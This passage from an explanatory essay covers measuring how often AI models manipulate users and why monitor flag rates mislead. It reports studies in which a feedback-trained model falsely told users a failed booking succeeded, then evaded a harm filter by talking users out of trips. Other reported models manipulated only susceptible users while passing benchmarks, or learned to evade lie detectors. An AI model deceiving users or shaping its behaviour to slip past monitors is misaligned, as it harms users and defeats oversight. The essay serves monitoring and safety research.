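But the check can't detect every failure. If the 800 false alarms were split evenly between the two bands, the counts would be almost identical to those in the table for a real doubling. No one could then tell from the scores whether manipulation or honest deadlines had increased, so someone would have to read the conversations.

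In practice, few of the causes listed above change only the prevalence. A new model writes in a different style, a new topic brings different hard negatives, and milder manipulation is harder to detect, as the spectrum effect in medicine would suggest. Label shift is most plausible when an existing behaviour spreads, for example when more apps adopt the same manipulative system prompt. Lipton and colleagues tested their method on images of digits and everyday objects, creating each shift by resampling the categories. Their good results show that the method works when its assumption is true, but not how often it is true.

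*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when one model replaces another. Two language models judged whether Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but both judges were much worse at evaluating its answers than Qwen's. Their uncorrected verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points for one judge and 22 for the other.

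Measuring the judges' errors separately for each model removed the false certainty, but with one judge the plausible range for the difference between the models ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. Another method starts from a human-labelled sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points. This was an unusually bad case, and the judges were grading facts rather than manipulation. Still, an operator that launches a new model should have people label some of its conversations before comparing its prevalence of manipulation with the old model's.

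### A rise in Claude's feedback data

The longest published trend for anything close to manipulation also has several possible causes. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment potential in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or regretted their actions also increased that summer, then became less common towards the end of the period.

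Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations:

- People talked to Claude more about high-risk subjects. This did happen, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so it can't be the whole explanation.
- Users seemed more vulnerable. They may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations.
- The new models behaved differently. The timing fits the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rates rose over several months instead of jumping at the release.
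- Better models gave users fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations made up more of the ratings.

The last effect could be substantial. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are worrying and 500 are complaints about failed tasks. If the complaints fall by half, the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though the number of worrying conversations is still 50.

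The study applied the same classifier and prompts to the whole period, which rules out a change in the definitions but not in the classifier's error rates. For instance, if newer Claude models wrote more warmly, the classifier might have mistaken more ordinary sympathy for sycophancy. The rise in the ratings data is real, but it is weak evidence of a similar rise across all of Claude's traffic, and even weaker evidence that a particular model caused it.

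### When should the threshold move?

Under the earlier rule for the best threshold, doubling the prevalence halves the likelihood ratio needed to make flagging a conversation worthwhile. But the operator loses little by reacting slowly. For the monitor with a d′ of 3, if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, keeping the old threshold loses about 2.5% of the achievable net benefit after prevalence doubles and about 13% after it increases tenfold.

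The operator therefore has time to confirm a change before moving the threshold, and moving it too soon can be harmful. If an apparent rise in prevalence comes from false alarms, lowering the threshold will produce more of them. An operator that then estimates prevalence with the old error rates will see a further rise and may lower the threshold again.

The threshold used to measure trends should stay fixed. If an operator flags every score above 0.90 in March and above 0.80 in June, the two flag rates aren't comparable. If it always flags the highest-scoring 0.05% of conversations, its flag rate will be 0.05% however much manipulation there is. Operators can solve this by storing the scores and using a fixed threshold for the trend and a separate, adjustable one for cautions and blocks. When the monitor itself changes, running the old and new versions on the same conversations shows how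 much of a change in the flag rate comes from the monitor.

Pinterest separates measurement from enforcement more completely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day what share of the content people view breaks its rules. It uses weighted sampling, as in the earlier example of reading more conversations near the threshold, to favour content that its enforcement models score as risky. A language model then labels the sample, so the enforcement models affect only which content is sampled. When the risk scores were made less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its margin of error grew by up to 63%.

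Dobi and colleagues treat any sudden rise in the estimate as suspect, because labelling errors mostly push it up when violations are rare. After an alert, the system labels the same sample again, and experts check the cases that most influence the result. If the labelling was wrong, the team corrects the estimates for the affected days. The team also found that day-to-day changes often came more from labelling decisions and shifts in topic than from sampling error, so a larger sample alone wouldn't have helped.

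The system has run for over a year, and with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day it can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. An operator monitoring manipulation should expect less precision, since people disagree more about manipulation than about many content rules. Reviewers can also start to count milder cases as manipulation when it becomes rarer, which could hide a real fall in prevalence.

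### When training removes only what the monitor detects

Training on flags can lower the flag rate without reducing manipulation. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are manipulative. The monitor catches 95% of the 800 that are overt and 20% of the 200 that are subtle, so its overall sensitivity is 80%. If training turns every overt case into a subtle one, there are still 1,000 manipulative conversations, but correct flags fall from 800 to 200. An operator that still assumed a sensitivity of 80% would wrongly conclude that manipulation had fallen by about three quarters.

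Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed a change of this kind the year before the GPT-4o episode, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. The users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

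The researchers then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The model stopped lying about the bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was much worse at recognising this as harmful.

Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in many of the tests, so it doesn't always backfire. The tests used simulated users, conversations of only one or two turns, and models that were small by current standards. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) likewise reports that training with a detector can make a model honest or lead it to evade the detector. An operator therefore can't assume which result it will get.

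Standard benchmarks may not show whether a model has become manipulative. In another experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, only 2% of simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved those scores but did little to reduce the harm.

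In the extreme case, a monitor flags nothing because it misses all the manipulation that remains. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a language-model judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. No correction can recover the true rate from a flag rate of zero, so only independent human labels can show whether the problem has gone. Planting manipulative conversations from before the training wouldn't help either, because the monitor would still catch 95% of the overt ones and the operator would wrongly conclude that it worked as well as ever.

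After training against a monitor, an operator should check the result with a monitor that wasn't used in the training, and have people read a fresh sample of unflagged conversations. The operator can also look for evidence outside the text. In the booking task, it could compare the tool's error log with what the model told each customer. That would catch both the lie and the remark about the weather, because the customer wasn't told in either case that the booking had failed.
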